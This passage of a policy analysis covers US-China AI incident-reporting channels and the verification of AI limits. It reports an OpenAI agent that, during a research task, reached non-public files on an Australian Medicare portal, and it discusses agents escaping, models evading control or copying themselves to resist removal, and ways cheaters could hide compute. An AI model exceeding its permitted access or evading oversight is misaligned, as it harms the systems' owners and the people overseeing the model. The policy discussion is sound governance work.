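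The reporting deadline could run from when an incident happens or from when the company discovers it. Counting from the incident would punish companies for not reporting on time what they had no way of knowing about. Counting from discovery is fairer, but it would reward companies for not looking for incidents unless a separate rule required them to monitor their agents.

A company must also choose between a quick report and a complete one. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and then give the Australian agencies a detailed account. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had learnt it was "better to inform, even with partial information".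 At the same hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards said his company would have given notice within days. A quick report will contain mistakes, but it lets the victim change its passwords before the investigation is finished.

Fear of blame also delays reports. Bessent holds OpenAI's management responsible for the Hugging Face break-in and wants developers to be liable for what their agents do. Liability encourages companies to prevent accidents, but also to hide them. Under a compromise in place since 1976, American pilots can report mistakes to NASA, and the aviation regulator waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The waiver excludes accidents and crimes. An AI developer could similarly escape a fine for an error it reported on time, while still paying for any damage.

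### Which events deserve a warning

The three specialists who discussed triggers with VOA would set different thresholds for using the channel. Triolo thinks unauthorised access by an agent would probably be enough. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to concentrate on grave physical or economic harm, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and putting the hospital out of action. His colleague Melanie Sisson divides incidents into accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research, and deliberate attacks that use AI. She would want both countries' leaders to be told quickly if an incident affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

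Chan's threshold would produce fewer messages, and officials would probably take each one more seriously. But damage often becomes clear only after days of investigation, while access is usually easier to establish. A government that finds a foreign AI agent in its files may also suspect spying even if nothing is broken. The channel could therefore use Triolo's trigger to decide whether to send a notice, and the severity of the harm to decide how quickly to send it and to whom.

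| Grade | Example | Notice due after the company's report | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | An agent reads non-public files abroad and does no damage | 48 hours | Technical staff in both capitals |
| Serious | An AI-driven attack shuts down a hospital | 12 hours | The two deputies and their chairs |
| Critical | An agent enters nuclear command systems or the controls of a power grid | 1 hour | Both presidents |

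Sisson's distinction affects who can give the warning. A developer should know when its own agent escapes, but may know nothing about criminals using its model elsewhere. Bessent said on 20 November that attackers were already using "dangerous" Chinese AI models, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. If the attackers had downloaded an open-weight model, the Chinese developer would have no record of the attack. The victim's government would then usually have to send the first message, so the form needs a version for requesting help.

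### What one government sends the other

Governments could commit to sending a notice for every listed event or decide case by case. Discretion is easier to accept, but a commitment works better because, without one, the other government cannot tell whether silence means that nothing happened. The duty officer should be able to send a minor notice without political approval, and a serious one should go out at the deadline unless a named senior official stops it in writing.

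The duty to report incidents could not realistically cover a government's own spying. Neither the United States nor China would report an operation it had ordered, and requiring them to do so would only encourage false notices.

A short form would do for the first message:

- when the event happened, and whether it is continuing
- which computers or accounts it affected
- what the agent or attacker did, in general terms
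- what the receiver should do now
- which facts the sender has confirmed and which it only suspects
- when the next update will come

The sender could withhold the model's weights, its training methods and the names of staff, but it should disclose the affected addresses and any theft of passwords, because the receiver needs this information to protect itself. Each government could write in its own language, with the headings and standard answers translated in advance.

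Triolo expects the work to need dedicated technical staff, either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. A week has 168 hours, and one employee covers about 35 of them after leave and training, so staffing one post around the clock takes about five people. Two posts, one for a computer specialist and one for a translator, would take ten. At $250,000 per person a year, they would cost $2.5 million annually.

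### Questions, evidence and closing the case

Staff at the receiving desk should confirm receipt within an hour, even if they have nothing else to say. After that, they will want to know whether the agent still has access, what it copied and whether anyone told it to go there. Government officials should give the answers, so that a company cannot speak for its country, but the company's engineers should be on the call. "We do not know yet" has to be an acceptable first reply, because otherwise officials will guess.

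The receiver also needs obligations. It could agree to use the information only for defence and to wait 72 hours before publicly accusing the sender, while remaining free to disconnect its computers at once. Publicity was a concern in Australia too. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes emails released in parliament in which government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they did. Requiring each side to give the other a day's notice of any public statement would help avoid this problem.

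A case can close when the agent has lost its access, the victim has repaired the weakness and both desks have recorded the cause. If the desks disagree about the cause, each should file its own finding, and the two deputies can discuss the disagreement at their next meeting. Some cases will end without an explanation, but recording them is still useful because comparing several intrusions with the same pattern may help explain them.

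### The Australian breach as a timing test

On 19 June 2026 in Australia (18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent working on a question about medical spending reached non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The company emailed the Australian government about the breach on 10 September, 83 days later.

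We can use Information Age's timeline to divide the delay into stages and compare them with the procedure above. Suppose the portal had been Chinese and the channel had existed.

| Stage | Days in Australia | Days with the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI recorded it, by 12 August | 54 | 54 |
| Until OpenAI's warning arrived, on 10 September | 29 | 3 |
| Until somebody read it | 1.5 | Less than 1 hour |
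| Until the agency took the portal offline, on 15 September | 4 | Up to 4 |
| Total | About 88 | Up to 61 |

The procedure would have saved about 27 days, almost all of them because it requires a report to Washington within 24 hours. If OpenAI had kept the breach to itself until 10 September, the channel would have saved a day and a half on the Chinese side and might have lost two days on the American side while officials graded the report. On this evidence, a good domestic reporting rule matters much more than a fast channel between Washington and Beijing.

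The longest stage was the 54 days between the breach and its discovery, and no channel could have shortened it unless OpenAI had looked sooner or China had noticed the intrusion itself. If China had noticed, its investigators could have sent an address and a time through the channel and asked for an explanation. OpenAI's own review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so a search that started from those details would have been much quicker.

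There were also delays on the receiving end. OpenAI emailed an address for public tips, which staff checked once a day. Kwon later admitted that OpenAI had treated the breach as a technical matter and should have contacted officials directly, according to Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, Avustralya'da kırılan güveni yeniden kazanmak için çalışacak*. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, learned of the breach on 15 September, and the prime minister's office on 19 September. That day, a ministerial staffer asked whether anyone had told Australia's AI Safety Institute, and nobody had. Each desk therefore needs a list of the agencies it must inform.

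Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agency rated the breach as having low impact and that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the effects relatively minor. Under a threshold of serious harm, the United States would have had no reason to warn anyone. Yet The Business Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* reports that the prime minister called the breach unacceptable, and that the government set up a task force and a review that is considering reporting duties for AI companies. If the server had been Chinese, and officials had learned in September that an American AI agent had been in it in June, they would have had more reason than Australia, an American ally, to suspect espionage and doubt an apology.

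OpenAI told the inquiry that it now notifies affected parties immediately, and in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) it offered to help work out how developers and governments should identify and disclose such events. News reports that had reached Australian officials by 18 September described two deadlines for public disclosure: six business days for incidents that were ready to disclose, and 12 for those that needed a minor investigation. Counted from 12 August, the longer deadline would have fallen on 28 August, almost two weeks before the email.

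### The missing rules in both countries

No federal law or regulation in the United States requires AI developers to report safety incidents to the government, and federal bills on the subject have stalled in Congress, according to Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute and the researcher Simon Hedlin in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. Some states have passed their own rules. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. From January 2027, New York will require a report within 72 hours. But those reports go to state offices, and California's definition would probably not have covered the Medicare breach.

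The voluntary accord that six American companies signed with Trump in September does not fill the gap. The signatories promised internal controls, teams to run them, external auditors and an independent committee to oversee the work, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Lee and Hedlin note that the accord neither requires companies to notify regulators nor sets deadlines for reports.

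Administration officials and SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on dates at a meeting on 3 December, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA (2026). Each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for controls that keep models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways" by 31 December 2026. The companies are to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, a date that Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) also reports. They will "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same day.

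The December milestone addresses the 54 days in the Australian case, because controls on unexpected access might have caught the agent at once. No milestone addresses the 29 days that followed. A company could discover an intrusion into a Chinese ministry on the first day and tell nobody in Washington without breaking any promise in the accord.

A new federal unit, the Super Intelligence Force, is working on ways to report breaches and other incidents to the government, but it has no regulatory powers. CAISI, the main testing agency, has an annual budget of $15 million. Its British counterpart has almost $90 million, even though American developers released 59 notable models last year and British developers released one. The ten-person desk described above would take a sixth of CAISI's budget, so Congress would have to fund it separately.

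China has the opposite problem. Its government has broad power over technology companies, but Lee and Hedlin describe oversight as scattered among the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the industry ministry, the planning commission, the science ministry and others. Some of these agencies lack technical staff. Many of the best specialists work in private research institutes, which cannot demand access to a company's models or internal logs. General rules on network incidents, in force since November 2025, give Chinese network operators between one and four hours to report a serious incident. These rules are mainly meant to make victims report, so they probably do not cover a developer whose agent broke into someone else's computer.

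A Chinese desk would probably work best at the CAC, which can give orders to companies, with engineers on loan from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, part of the industry ministry's system. The China AI Safety and Development Association is the obvious counterpart to CAISI, but it seems less suitable as a host. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that the association mainly represented China abroad and did not test models itself, although some of its members do, including the academy. Its relationship to the government was unclear, and its listed telephone number and address were at Tsinghua University.

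Open-weight models make the gap in China harder to close. An American developer that sells access through its own servers can search its records for an attack, while a developer that publishes its weights has far fewer records to search. The United States might therefore send many more warnings than it received, and critics in Washington could cite the imbalance as proof of Chinese bad faith, even though much of it came from how the two industries release their models.

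### Earlier channels between rivals

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the American government needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The next year, the two governments set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. It carried text rather than voice, and each side wrote in its own language for the receiver to translate. Operators sent test messages every hour. During the Middle East war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, and President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow why American aircraft were flying towards the fighting. An AI channel would similarly let each government explain alarming activity before the other draws its own conclusion.

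The closest precedent for an AI incident channel is the September 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on reducing the risk of nuclear war. Each country promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The country that owned the weapon had to try to make it harmless. Either country could also ask for information about an unexplained event. The word "unexplained" is worth copying in an AI agreement, because a government may know that something has gone wrong with an AI agent long before it knows why.

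The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 was meant to stop American and Soviet warships and aircraft from harassing each other. It banned simulated attacks on the other side's ships, required ships to signal their intentions and had naval attachés exchange information about collisions. Senior naval officers also met every year to review incidents, and they kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. Professionals who shared a practical problem kept the agreement going when relations between their leaders were poor. An AI channel run by engineers might last in the same way, if the two governments let the engineers meet without a summit.

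The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to create Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, and the centres' role expanded to include computer incidents in 2013, according to War on the Rocks (2026). On 31 October 2016, President Obama used the link to warn President Putin about interference in the American election through computer networks, although such a channel cannot make the other government act on a warning.

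American and Chinese experience is less encouraging. In September 2015, Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets through computer networks for commercial gain. They also promised timely answers to requests for help with malicious cyber activity, a twice-yearly dialogue to review the quality of those answers, and a hotline for cases that stalled. In 2016, the security company FireEye reported a decline in Chinese intrusions, but the decline had begun before the agreement. By 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise. An AI channel should include a similar review of answers. Ministers ran the 2015 agreement's dialogue, and it lapsed after 2017.

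Contacts between the two militaries failed more abruptly. On 5 August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China cancelled talks between military commanders, defence policy talks and meetings on safety at sea, and suspended talks on climate change. On 4 February 2023, hours after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart and China refused. High-level military contact resumed only in December 2023, after Biden and Xi met in California.

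### The case for the channel and the objections

War on the Rocks treats the channel as a confidence-building measure, not arms control, and McGuire sees the dialogue the same way. The channel addresses a real risk. According to War on the Rocks, Washington and Beijing came close to war last spring, during the American military operation against Iran, because of an intelligence report that AI had generated and that was false. A voluntary measure can also give an early sign of trouble if a government suddenly stops sending notices.

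Chinese officials could leave an AI warning unanswered, as they refused Austin's call. Beijing has tended to treat military contact as a reward for good relations, and some Chinese officials have argued that crisis lines encourage American forces to take risks near China's coast. They would have more reason to read an AI notice, because it would tell them how to protect Chinese computers. Unlike a phone call, a written notice also serves its main purpose even if nobody replies. The channel would be less reliable if a Chinese AI agent caused damage during a dispute over Taiwan and Washington needed an answer. Daily test messages would at least show that the line was working and that any silence was deliberate.

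Too many false alarms could make the channel less useful. Suppose that companies send the American desk 200 reports a year, and in ten of them an agent really entered a Chinese computer. If the staff recognise nine of the ten but also wrongly flag 10 per cent of the other 190, they will send 28 notices, of which 19 are false. A second, independent check that catches 90 per cent of the errors and loses 10 per cent of the real cases would leave about ten notices, eight of them real. This check is worth the extra hours for minor events, but for a critical event the desk should send the notice at once and mark it as unconfirmed.

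Either government could also use the channel to gather intelligence. A notice reveals something about what the sender's models can do, and a reply reveals how well the receiver monitors its networks. A notice might also describe a flaw in software that both countries use. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report such flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and American analysts suspect that China's intelligence services see the reports. When Washington sends such a notice, it should therefore tell the software's maker at the same time and give Beijing the remedy before the technical details. Triolo thinks that a channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that its durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

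Both desks should sit in civilian agencies, with a written rule on which other departments may see a notice and for what purpose. Trump put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of the Super Intelligence Force. If the force also ran the American desk, every Chinese admission would go straight to the head of the American intelligence services, which would make it harder to persuade Chinese companies to report incidents. China would have the same difficulty with American companies if its security ministry ran the Chinese desk.

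## Agreeing limits on AI and checking that they are kept

A government needs some evidence before it can rely on a distrusted rival's promise of restraint, and how much it needs depends on the promise. It can act on a warning from that rival without such evidence, because a precaution such as changing a password does little harm if the warning was false.

| Commitment | Example | What the other side could check |
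|---|---|---|
| Statement of principle | Humans will control nuclear weapons | Whether leaders repeat it |
| Exchange of testing methods | A way to test whether a model helps make pathogens | Whether the method works on a public model |
| Shared test results | The safety scores of each side's newest models | Whether a second test gives the same score |
| Limit on a use | No AI attacks on hospitals | Some of the damage, but seldom who or what caused it |
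| Limit on training | No training run above 10^26 operations | Chips, power and records, mostly with the other side's help |

### Human control of weapons

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and both governments included this in their written accounts. The understanding that Bessent described on 20 November 2026 is broader but has a weaker basis because, according to VOA, no written statement released after the Shenzhen talks included it.

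| Point | November 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the wording | Both governments' written accounts | Bessent's television interview |
| Decisions covered | Use of nuclear weapons | "Major military actions", or all military decisions |
| Role of humans | Control | Be "involved" |
| Means of checking | None | None |

Bessent gave a third version in that interview, saying that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Under that wording, a general could approve the start of a campaign and then let a machine choose the targets for weeks.

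The word "involved" most needs a definition. If an AI system proposes 300 targets an hour and one officer approves them, the officer has 12 seconds for each. That officer is involved but hardly controls the decision. "Major" could refer to the number of deaths, the type of weapon or the target. A definition based on deaths could leave out a cyberattack that shuts down a power grid, since it might kill nobody on the first day. The two militaries also use "autonomous" differently. A Pentagon directive revised in 2023 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". China's 2018 position paper at the UN applied the term to weapons that operate entirely without human intervention and that nobody can stop once they start. Few real weapons would meet that definition, so a ban based on it would prohibit very little.

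The nuclear statement is easier to define because everyone can recognise a nuclear explosion. But an outsider could not tell from the explosion, or from the missile in flight, whether a person had ordered the strike. A military could also switch its software from human approval to automatic fire in minutes, and the records would be on networks that neither country would open to the other.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to decide and act faster than an adversary. An army that wants speed has the most reason to take humans out of its decisions during a war, when no inspector would be present. Liao thinks that without defined limits, commanders under pressure could come to depend on AI recommendations. He also says that specialists still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war.

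Working through a few such scenarios together would be a reasonable next step. The two militaries could then exchange written rules on which rank of officer must authorise which action. Each government would know what the other had promised, although the rules would not prove compliance. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) suggested an official dialogue on military AI that would build on the 2024 statement.

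### Testing methods and test results

Governments can share a testing method without revealing how their models scored. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, suggests exchanging tests for whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately evade control. The United States could contribute its longer tradition of research on frontier safety, and China its several years' experience of mandatory registration and testing, with technical standards from experts in industry, universities and government. Bessent planned to raise this in Shenzhen, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

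A country that receives a testing method from the other can check it by trying it on an open-weight model such as DeepSeek's R1, since both countries can run the same model. But it should not receive every test question, because a list of questions about making a pathogen is partly a guide to making one, and a developer that knows the questions in advance can train its model to pass.

Test results are harder to trust because a developer could test a weakened version of its model or leave out a test that went badly. American officials can download an open-weight Chinese model and repeat the test themselves, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's models in 2025, but Chinese officials cannot do the same with a closed American model. Even companies in the same country find this difficult. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* that Anthropic and OpenAI came close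 earlier in 2026 to an agreement to stress-test each other's public models.

In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong of Tsinghua University wants assessments to rest on tests others can repeat. She also points to cryptography that can prove an event took place without revealing a model's weights or data. For example, a developer could publish a short code calculated from its model and later prove that the model with that code produced the reported answers. This would expose a false score but would not show whether the developer had a more capable model it never tested.

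### Limits on uses and on training

A ban on a particular use of AI is simple to write, but the victim of a cyberattack may not be able to prove that AI carried it out or that a government ordered it. Drafters could remove the first problem by banning the act regardless of the tool used. If neither country may attack the other's nuclear command systems by any means, nobody has to prove that an AI agent was responsible.

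*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) proposes monitoring the compute used for military AI, on the grounds that similar controls on general frontier models are more contentious. But armed forces are least likely to accept monitors, and they could avoid the controls by using a model a company trained in a civilian data centre.

Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so a limit on training would cover something visible. The history of nuclear testing suggests how much that matters. By early 1963 the United States wanted at least seven on-site inspections a year to check a complete test ban, and the Soviet Union offered three. They settled for a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from a distance. It allowed underground tests, which according to War on the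 Rocks would have required intrusive checks, and both countries kept testing underground for almost three decades. The United States and China could make the same trade by limiting only the largest training runs, but they would risk the same result if developers made progress with smaller runs.

A conditional limit might be easier to accept. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues for a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. For example, the parties could agree to stop larger training runs if a model learns to copy itself to outside computers and resist removal. Neither government would give up anything until that happened. But the leading developer would probably see the sign first, and its government would have to report the discovery that obliged it to stop.

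Kyle Chan of Brookings considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. There is still reason to prepare, since verification tools take years to build. In a July 2026 letter, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to develop the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The American think tank IFP, which reports the letter, recommends using the US-China dialogue to prepare verification measures. Washington could also act alone, as ChinaTalk argues, and a limit it imposes only on itself needs no Chinese inspection.

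### Six ways to check

A verifier has to establish that declared data centres obey the rules and that no undeclared data centre is breaking them, and no single method does both.

| Method | What it can detect | Secrets it exposes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Contradictions with other evidence | Sites, capacity and plans | Possible now, but governments lack company data |
| Chip and data-centre accounting | Missing chips | Customers and total capacity | About a year for first checks on exports |
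| Power and satellite monitoring | Large buildings, cooling and power use | Little that is not already visible | In use |
| Inspections | Chip numbers and, with tools, what the chips do | Layout, security and possibly code | Counting now, checks on use still in development |
| On-chip mechanisms | Location and type of work | Workloads, if the design is poor | Partly available, with strong versions years away |
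| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and research | Research ideas and personal information | Possible now, but weak where witnesses fear punishment |

Declarations come first because the other methods check them against reality. Each government would list its large data centres, its chips and its planned training runs. Companies hold this information, and Lee and Hedlin note in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that developers in neither country now give their government everything that even an incident channel would need. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that self-reporting cannot replace external oversight.

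Inspectors can expose a false declaration by accounting for a country's AI chips. Suppose factories have delivered 500,000 chips to the country. Inspectors count 470,000 in declared data centres and hold certificates of destruction for 10,000, so 20,000 are missing. At 10^15 useful operations a second each, the missing chips could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 58 days.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, examine checks that could start within about a year. The checks would test whether a chip is still where it should be, whether its buyer or user is legitimate, and whether anyone is using it for a prohibited purpose. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, exporters or accredited auditors could carry them out. The checks are meant for American export controls, so a treaty would need equivalent checks for the chips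 Huawei makes in China.

Satellites can photograph a new data centre and its power lines, and heat sensors can suggest whether it is running. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip from 2022, uses about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of servers and cooling, so 10,000 of them need about 14 megawatts. That much power is hard to hide but not unusual for a factory. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) acknowledges that its detection threshold of about 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on a single analysis, and that the effect of active concealment needs more study.

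An inspector inside a data centre can count the chips but can learn almost nothing about what they are computing without special tools, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. One such tool would measure the traffic between chips. Training a model with present methods needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished one, so inspectors could require slow cables in data centres that are only allowed to run models. They could also rerun a sample of declared jobs and compare the results, though this would need access to some code and data.

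Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could weigh vehicles leaving a former missile plant and X-ray some of them, but could not enter the plant. Monitors at the edge of a data centre could similarly record its power use, heat and network traffic. These records would reveal fewer secrets than inspections inside, but would leave more doubt about what the chips were doing.

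On-chip mechanisms would let a chip report its location or produce a signed record of its work. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips already support confidential computing, which protects data during a calculation and can provide some evidence of what ran. The Oxford initiative considers this usable today on a limited scale for work that is not very sensitive, but thinks the most sensitive work would need serious investment in secure data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the MIRI draft, relies on an estimate that mechanisms able to withstand a capable state would take two to five years.

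Trust in the hardware is another problem. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chip, which the company denied. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) tries to avoid such disputes by taking evidence from the data that enters and leaves a group of chips. Someone still has to interpret that evidence to check compliance.

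People may notice violations that instruments miss. An engineer, for example, would know about a secret training run even if the building looked like a warehouse. But a Chinese engineer who reported a military project could be prosecuted for revealing state secrets, and an American engineer might be too. A promise of asylum would help, though some officials would see it as an invitation to defect.

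Several imperfect methods can together be more likely to detect cheating than any one of them alone. If accounting had a 30 per cent chance of exposing a secret project, power monitoring another 30 per cent and whistleblowers 20 per cent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8), or about 61 per cent. That is above the one-in-three chance that deters cheating in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. But the calculation assumes that the methods fail independently. A state that hides a data centre well will probably also choose its staff carefully, so the real chance of detection would probably be lower.

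### The joint paper of November 2026

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) studies how the two countries could apply such methods. Twelve American, Chinese and European specialists wrote the paper, which was published through the Safe AI Forum on 24 November. It draws on lessons from past cooperation and examines how to turn a general goal into a claim that somebody can check. For example, the goal "Neither side will race recklessly" could become the claim "This data centre ran no training job above 10^25 operations in March", which inspectors could compare with records.

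The paper discusses three approaches to checking a claim: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. The names suggest that the first relies on people who examine an organisation, the second on technical proof that a calculation took place as declared, and the third on controls in chips or data centres. Shih and colleagues call the three complementary and do not favour one. That seems right for the example above, where auditors could check the March records, a cryptographic proof could show that nobody had altered them, and meters in the building could show whether the chips had done more work than the records showed.

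Earlier joint work on nuclear security was promising but fragile. In the 1990s, American and Chinese weapons laboratories cooperated on protecting and accounting for nuclear material, and they gave a joint demonstration in Beijing in 1998. The programme ended soon afterwards, when a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. International inspection inside China has lasted longer. According to *Local detours on a narrow path*, the IAEA inspects Chinese civilian nuclear sites alongside two national agencies, and this could be a precedent for AI even though Chinese regulators often lack independence.

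Shih and colleagues call for research and development that both countries can trust, followed by testing and work with public authorities and industry. They expect more capable AI to require more ambitious arrangements, and acknowledge that some mechanisms are more mature than others. The two governments could start with a joint test at a small data centre that holds no secrets, where engineers from each country would try to deceive the other's meter. A failed test would do little harm and would show which methods were not ready for a treaty.

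### The draft agreement on superintelligence

Scher and colleagues go much further than the two governments have. They propose a ban on creating superintelligence, possibly for decades. They define superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity.

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. The Council could act only by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work under a director-general who serves a four-year term, renewable once. The director-general could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Either country could veto the Technical Body's decisions.

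| Rule | Number in the draft |
|---|---|
| New training is banned | Above 10^24 FLOP |
| Further training of models that predate the agreement is banned | Above 10^23 FLOP |
| Training needs approval and monitoring | Above 10^22 FLOP |
| Chip clusters must be in declared sites | Above 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025 |
| Time to find, list and move those clusters | 120 days |
| Updates to each country's chip register | At least every 90 days |
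| Notice before chips move | 14 days |
| Inspections of suspected sites | Up to 20 a year in each country, with access within 24 hours |

A developer planning a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing at the site. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if it found worrying abilities. Developers could get exceptions for work such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

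The draft would let existing AI services continue on monitored chips and let large data centres remain privately owned. Factories would have to let the technical body track new AI chips from production to installation, or stop making them. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, but would not sell them to non-members unless the body made an exception.

Compute limits alone would not stop progress, so the draft also restricts research. The restrictions cover research into better training methods for general AI, ways to train outside monitored sites, advances in making AI chips and more efficient chip designs. Members could not fund, teach or publish research that the technical body prohibited. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track their job changes and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

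The draft also includes measures to discourage withdrawal. The Council could cap yearly chip production to prevent members from stockpiling chips before leaving. Transfers of chip-making equipment would need the Council's consensus, which would depend partly on the risk of the buyer withdrawing. A country that withdrew would normally lose its supply of chips from members, and they could still act against it if it tried to build superintelligence.

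### Four objections to the draft

Scher and colleagues argue that intelligence agencies probably already know where the largest data centres are, and that whistleblowers and inspections would help find others that a country tried to hide. They are less confident about small sites. The following table combines their estimates with the time each cluster would need, assuming their rate of about 10^15 useful operations a second per chip.

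| H100-equivalents | Power needed | Time to reach 10^24 | Time to reach 10^26 | Ease of finding, according to the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 MW | 3 hours | 12 days | Easy |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 28 hours | 4 months | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 0.14 MW | 4 months | 32 years | Perhaps quite difficult below this size |

A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could therefore break the draft's limit in less than two weeks. Under a limit of 10^26, a cheater would need far more chips or several years, and the other side would be much more likely to notice. A high limit is easier to check but leaves developers free to train more dangerous models. Scher and colleagues chose the low one because nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous.

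Algorithmic progress would weaken any fixed limit on computing power. The draft assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, the cluster size that inspectors must monitor would fall from 16 chips to about two after two years, and to less than one after three. For this reason, the draft also restricts research. Its drafters estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, a number that governments could realistically track. However, they count about 70,000 people at top AI conferences and admit that a small group with ordinary computers might escape notice. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that research on verification could help people evade it, and that others could misuse the tools.

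Critics can also object that the system is intrusive, since Chinese inspectors would see American training code and both governments would track their own scientists. The draft would let inspectors read code on site but not remove data or storage devices, and military data centres could allow less physical access and rely more on automatic monitoring. Scher and colleagues answer the charge that the system helps authoritarian governments by arguing that superintelligence controlled by perhaps one to ten people would concentrate power far more. That answer will persuade only those who expect superintelligence soon. A government that doubts superintelligence is near will regard the surveillance as a certain harm and the benefit as speculative.

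Enforcement against a great power is the hardest problem. The draft requires the Council's consensus to inspect a suspected site, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stronger because such an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. A two-member AI council could adopt an automatic right to a few inspections a year and allow vetoes only after those had been used.

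The draft relies instead on the two powers' intelligence services, which would receive everything the technical body learned. If the evidence were credible and other measures failed, a member could take "protective actions", from cyber sabotage to military attacks on AI hardware. It would have to explain its purpose publicly, limit harm to civilians and stop once the threat had ended. Scher and colleagues justify this as self-defence against a danger to everyone. But an American attack on a Chinese data centre could start a nuclear war, so the threat to attack would be credible only if Washington feared the Chinese AI model more than that war. Scher and colleagues accept that neither government is worried enough to sign such an agreement today, and propose reaching it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building.

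### What to do after a suspected breach

A party that suspects cheating has many options short of withdrawing. Under the draft, it first questions the other side privately. The other side must acknowledge the question within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that fails, the Council can look for more evidence, and if it finds a violation, it can demand extra monitoring, require the surrender of hardware or call for sanctions. But the Council acts by consensus and the accused power is a member, so the suspecting party also needs measures it can take alone.

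Suspending a matching duty is the most useful of these. After Russia suspended its participation in the New START treaty in February 2023, the United States stopped sending data on its nuclear forces and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. It said it would still respect the treaty's limits on warheads and would reverse its measures if Russia complied again. To punish secrecy without restarting the race, a country that was refused an inspection under an AI agreement could refuse the next one on its own territory while continuing to obey the training limit.

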